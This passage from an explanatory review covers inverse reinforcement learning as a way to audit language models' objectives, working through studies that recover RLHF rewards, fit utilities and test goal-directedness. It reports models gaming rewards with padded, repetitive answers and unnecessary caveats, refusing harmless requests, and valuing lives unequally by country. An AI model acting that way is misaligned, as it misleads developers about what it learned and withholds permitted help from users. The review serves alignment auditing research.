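Researchers have begun to apply these methods to trained AI systems, mostly language models. They can judge an inferred objective by whether it predicts more choices of the kind used to fit it, whether it matches the reward that developers used in training (if they know that reward), or whether it predicts what the system does in situations unlike the data. A safety test needs the last of these, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others. In the shopping example, logarithms and square roots predicted the same purchases until a price changed. Similarly, a navigation system can score perfectly on a reward for speed while favouring toll roads.

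### Inverting reinforcement learning from human feedback

Several studies start with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a baseline model and a reward model, a program that scores responses. Training then changes the baseline model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. Ideally, the trained model's probabilities π(y) for the responses y to a prompt

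maximize Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where R is the reward, π₀(y) is the baseline model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty.

This is a convex forward problem. Its feasible set contains every way of distributing probability over the responses, and the penalty supplies the curvature. The stationarity condition gives the reward directly:

R(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + c,

where c is the same for every response to the prompt. Suppose the baseline model answers an insult politely half the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time. The polite reply must then earn β ln 9, or 2.2β, more than the rude one. Potential shaping causes no ambiguity here, because the whole response counts as one action and no later states follow.

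However, this reward describes only the change that training made. If the baseline model was already polite 90% of the time, the formula would give both replies the same reward, although the trained model is just as polite as before. The method therefore cannot detect an aim that a model acquired before RLHF. The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum.

### Recovering a reward that researchers chose

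An observer can't list every response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty fragments. Researchers therefore compare samples from the trained model with samples from the baseline model.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then looked for a reward function of the form w·h(y) + b, where h(y) is the model's internal representation of a text, that scores non-toxic texts above toxic ones. For each pair of texts, let x be the reward of the non-toxic text minus that of the toxic one. Their loss is −x when the order is right and −2x when it is wrong. This loss is convex in w, and the algorithm they describe limits the length of w to 1.

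On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had sorted the training examples by toxicity. Almost any classifier trained on the same representations would learn to detect toxicity from those examples, and an observer who did not suspect that toxicity was the target would not have known how to sort them. But when the original RLHF had gone poorly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, which is chance, so the result did depend on that training.

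Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered reward to train the smaller model again. It then wrote toxic text 6.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% after the original RLHF and 12.4% before it. The larger model did so 22.3% of the time with the recovered reward, 22.2% after the original RLHF and 23.7% before it, so the original RLHF had produced little change to reproduce.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the saved rewards classified text about equally well, but some heavily penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They consider this variety a strength, since a developer can pick the reward that suits the task. An auditor can't choose this way, because an auditor needs to find the reward that the existing model pursues. The 60 saved rewards also come from a single run, so they don't show the size of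 the full set of rewards that fit the data.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the stationarity formula more directly in *IR³*. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the baseline model, and train a neural network to identify the trained model's response. The probability it assigns to each response is proportional to exp(R(y)). The baseline probabilities and the constant c cancel, so the observer needs only samples from the two models.

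They trained the language model Llama-2-7B separately on five known reward models and compared each recovered reward with the true one. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84–88% of pairs. They then retrained the baseline model on the recovered rewards. The retrained models averaged 4.41 on the true rewards, compared with 4.55 for the original trained models and 2.15 for the baseline, so the recovered rewards reproduced 94% of the improvement.

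Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the trained model's responses without first fitting a separate reward, did slightly better, with 4.52. Successful retraining is therefore only indirect evidence that the recovered reward is right.

Beigi and colleagues wanted the reward mainly so that they could break it into contributions from individual features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal representation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, so that each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Using examples of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what developers wanted, they flagged features whose contributions were unusually high. For models that wrote needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, including repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

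The flagged features contribute more to a randomly chosen hacked response than to a randomly chosen normal one 86–91% of the time. The corresponding figure for the original reward score and simple rules was 58–79%. When Beigi and colleagues penalized the flagged features in further training, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. This is better evidence than a close fit, because the decomposition predicted the effect of an intervention. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, so it is of limited use against kinds nobody has anticipated.

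### An audit that reports its uncertainty

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian IRL to models with up to 8 billion parameters, again trained mainly to avoid toxic text. The reward is linear in fixed features of the text, the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the likelihood of each pair is

P(trained model's response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × difference in reward)).

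This is the same formula as in the contrastive method, but with one baseline response instead of four. The output is an approximate posterior over rewards instead of a single estimate.

On toxicity, the average reward ordered 75% of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. On helpfulness, it ordered about 73% correctly for both. Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. A model retrained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Auditors could use such retraining to expose a bad reward that looks acceptable on held-out pairs.

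The posterior narrowed greatly over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. They compare this result with a single-round fit that had almost the same accuracy, 76%, but a much wider posterior. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the difference must come from additional data or from the approximation. The approximation treats the weights as independent, which usually makes the posterior too narrow. A narrow posterior can also be centred on the wrong reward if the features or the behavioural model are wrong.

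They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the posterior's variance for a text and how unusual that text is. Much of this correlation follows from the formula for the variance, which for a linear reward with independent weights is Σσⱼ²φⱼ(y)², where σⱼ is the uncertainty about weight j and φⱼ(y) is the value of feature j for text y. The variance grows as the features move away from their average of zero, whether or not the estimated reward is correct. It is still useful as a warning. It distinguished texts with irrelevant keywords inserted from clean ones with a score of 0.86–0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

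### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

An observer who hasn't trained the system has no known reward to compare with, but can start from a small set of plausible aims. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech from cognitive science. In its scenario, someone has tasted a friend's cake and privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model picks one of eight remarks: four descriptions, such as "amazing", and their negations.

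In the forward problem, a speaker chooses a remark to maximize a weighted sum of three utilities. They measure how well the listener can work out the true rating, how good the remark makes the listener feel, and how clearly it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The speaker's choice is noisy, as in the Boltzmann model. People asked to be both informative and kind about a one-star cake tend to say it was "not amazing".

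Murthy and colleagues computed a posterior over the weights, the projected balance and the noise, starting from a uniform prior. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with and without extra reasoning. The reasoning versions put more weight on information than on kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the models' weights in the expected direction, and by more than such instructions move people's weights.

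The fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03 on held-out answers, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The fitted weights therefore predict answers to similar questions, but random weights are a weak baseline. In some prompts, Murthy and colleagues asked what another speaker would be likely to say. A model can answer this from what it has learned about people, even if its own answer would differ, so they also asked the question in the first and second person.

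Across eight training runs that combined two base models, two sets of feedback and two training algorithms, the weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to affect the result more than the feedback or the algorithm did. If this holds more widely, an observer who knows only the feedback will miss much of what determines a model's behaviour.

### Utilities from stated choices

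Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, do not start with a list of aims. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

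where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The forward problem is a noisy choice between two options, and the fit uses no features.

Larger models' answers fit this formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples. However, the procedure hides one kind of inconsistency, because Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders and combine the answers. A model that always picks the first option therefore looks indifferent.

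"Utility Engineering" fitted a curve a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If a is the same for both countries, this exchange rate is exp(gap/a), where gap is the difference between the two values of b. An exchange rate of ten requires a gap of 2.3a. Halving the gap would reduce the rate to about three, and doubling the gap would raise the rate to a hundred, so the order of the countries is much more reliable than the size of the exchange rate.

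The questions are also hypothetical, so the answers have no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues did test free-form decisions, for example by asking models which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Later work confirms that the answers are consistent but questions what they imply. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, but the paper also describes a gap between them and the models' behaviour. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and preferences inferred from these choices described the models' actions substantially better than stated preferences did. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that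 the context in which people use a model changes its preferences, so a ranking measured in one context may not apply in another.

Similar problems arise when a language model estimates somebody else's values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers broke such rules, and the paper concludes that no single utility function can faithfully summarize them. An assistant that inferred a person's values from these answers would carry the inconsistencies into its estimate.

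### Rewards as readable code

A list of weights on a network's internal features is hard for a person to check. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program. The model generates several programs from examples of successful behaviour and contrasting examples, then repeatedly revises the better ones using the cases they got wrong. The method keeps programs that score the successful states high and the others low.

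The language model is the observer here, not the system under study. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid tasks, the demonstrations came from a scripted program that solves each task optimally. With eight demonstrations per task, the recovered rewards separated successful from unsuccessful states perfectly on test data. An agent trained on one recovered reward for all 20 tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. On a new task, opening a matching door, the success rate was 35% with the recovered reward and 79% with the true reward.

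The lower success rate doesn't prove that the recovered reward was wrong. Sapora and colleagues found that an agent can fail to learn from a correct reward if it provides too little feedback along the way. Adding feedback through potential shaping greatly improved performance on a task with two doors. Retraining therefore tests both whether the reward is right and whether an agent can learn from it.

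Perfect separation can also be too easy to achieve. In a test on Android phones, the successful examples came from people using the Clock app and the others from apps such as Calendar, so a program that only checked whether the Clock app was open would separate them perfectly. The format's main advantage is that someone reading the code could spot this at once. Sapora and colleagues say that the method scales poorly to systems with very detailed states, and nobody has yet used it to audit a language model's own aims.

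### The same studies as inverse optimization

Chan and colleagues count approximate fits as inverse optimization, so all of these studies qualify. The table translates them into its terms.

| Study | Options compared | Loss | Normalization | Regularizer or prior | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | pairs of texts | uneven margin loss | weight vector no longer than 1 | linear reward | one reward, with other examples that fit |
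| Beigi and colleagues | one trained and four baseline responses | negative log-likelihood | noise level fixed at 1 | none stated | one reward |
| Bou and colleagues | one trained and one baseline response | negative log-likelihood | noise level fixed | Gaussian around zero | approximate posterior |
| Murthy and colleagues | eight remarks | negative log-likelihood | relative weights | uniform | posterior |
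| Mazeika and colleagues | two outcomes | error in predicted choice probabilities | zero point and scale are arbitrary | none stated | one utility distribution per outcome |
| Sapora and colleagues | successful and contrasting states | classification loss | set by the classifier | programs the language model tends to write | best program found |

None of these studies reports the full set of objectives that fit the observed behaviour. The two posteriors come closest, but they depend on the prior and on a fixed list of features. Only the studies of polite speech and stated preferences compare every option the model had. In the others, the true feasible set is too large for the observer to confirm that no better response existed.

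A literature search found no study that applies inverse linear or convex programming to a language model. Joselowitz and colleagues come closest, because they fit a linear reward with a convex loss and a limit on the weights. Beigi and colleagues derive the stationarity formula behind the contrastive method from maximum-entropy IRL, but it is also the solution of an inverse convex problem. Economists' tests of rational choice might be a better starting point. Mazeika and colleagues mention studies in which language models divide a budget, and an observer could analyse such choices with the KKT conditions, as in the shopping example.

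### When the objective is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows a system's objective may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a new situation, because its choice also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much this limits prediction. It assumes that the system maximizes expected utility, that the observer can see this utility in the data, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

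In the paper's main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in a certain state. In the training data, 40% of patients were in that state anyway. All of them did well on treatment 1 and half did well on treatment 0, so these patients contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage.

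The data don't show how the other 60% of patients would have responded if their blood pressure had been in that state. The system may believe that they would all do well on treatment 1 and badly on treatment 0, or the reverse. Its overall estimate of the advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment it would choose. If 80% of patients had been in that state, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.2 to 0.6, and the observer could predict that the system would choose treatment 1.

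The paper proves this condition in general and shows that data from several environments can narrow the range. If the system's information shows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

The system may also have adopted a proxy for the utility that developers measure. If the proxy is good with at least 90% probability whenever the measured outcome is good, the paper's lower bound on the perceived advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the measured utility, the bound is −1, the lowest value possible. Behaviour that matches a training reward is therefore weak evidence about new situations unless the observer also has evidence that the system adopted that reward.

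### Looking for one objective inside one model

All these methods assume that there is an objective to find. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They asked the model to reach a goal square in fully visible grids of different sizes and compared each move with the best possible ones.

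Every move was optimal in grids without obstacles, but only 67% of moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect these results from a system that pursues the goal but plans imperfectly.

Then the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves led towards it. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. An inverse method would fit this behaviour by giving the key a small positive weight. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may instead associate keys with progress, because keys matter in many games. A model that values keys should take a detour for one even after being told that it is useless, whereas a misleading association might disappear.

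To separate aims from beliefs, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed grid. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. But some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. The model's moves also fit the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed one in most conditions.

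When the researchers then altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered all of its layers at once, so it isn't yet clear that the model uses the information they decoded. Arghal and colleagues conclude that observers need to examine a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

In this experiment, the prompt gave the model its goal. A different prompt could send the same model to another square, so the observer infers the objective of the model together with its instructions. To find out what the model would pursue under any instructions, the observer would have to vary the prompt as well as the grid and look for weights in the inferred objective that stay the same. The attraction to useless keys may be one such weight, but the experiment used only one kind of task.
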